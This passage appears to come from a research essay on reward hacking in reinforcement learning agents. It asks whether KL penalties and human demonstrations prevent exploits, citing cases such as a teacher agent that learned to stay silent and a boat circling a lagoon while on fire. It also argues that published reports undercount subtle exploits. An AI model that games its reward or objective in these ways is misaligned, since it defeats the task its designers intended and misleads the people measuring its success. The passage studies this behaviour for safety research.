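The pattern is consistent with the idea that a penalty on the agent's own behaviour prevents exploits better than human data in memory or a human starting point. But such a penalty can also fail. Cohen and colleagues' teacher agent learned to stay silent despite a strict KL limit, and AlphaStar's exploiters found weaknesses in main agents that had a KL penalty throughout training.

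The choice of algorithm may partly explain why these exploits all came from agents without a KL penalty. DQfD and R2D3 choose actions by their estimated values and don't produce the action probabilities that a KL penalty normally compares, so researchers who used these methods had no simple way to add one.

### Suppressed exploits leave no reports

One case is enough to prove that demonstrations don't always prevent exploits, but case reports can't show how often they do. If a penalty keeps an agent from trying an exploit, researchers may never learn that the exploit existed. Nobody has counted how many agents have been trained with demonstrations, how many of their environments contained an exploit, or how many of the agents found one.

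The number of published exploits can't show how well a penalty works on its own, because it also depends on how many teams use the penalty. Suppose half of all agents trained without a penalty find an exploit, and researchers publish one in ten of the exploits that agents find. If 100 teams use a penalty that prevents 90% of exploits, five of their agents will find one, which gives an average of half a published report. The result is the same if ten teams use a penalty that prevents nothing.

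Researchers also can only report the exploits they notice. A boat that circles a lagoon while on fire is hard to miss, but researchers can overlook a robot opening the wrong drawer more often if its success rate is also rising. Published cases probably overrepresent bizarre exploits compared with those that resemble ordinary mistakes. Since an anchor penalises bizarre behaviour most heavily, these cases may make anchoring look more effective than it is.
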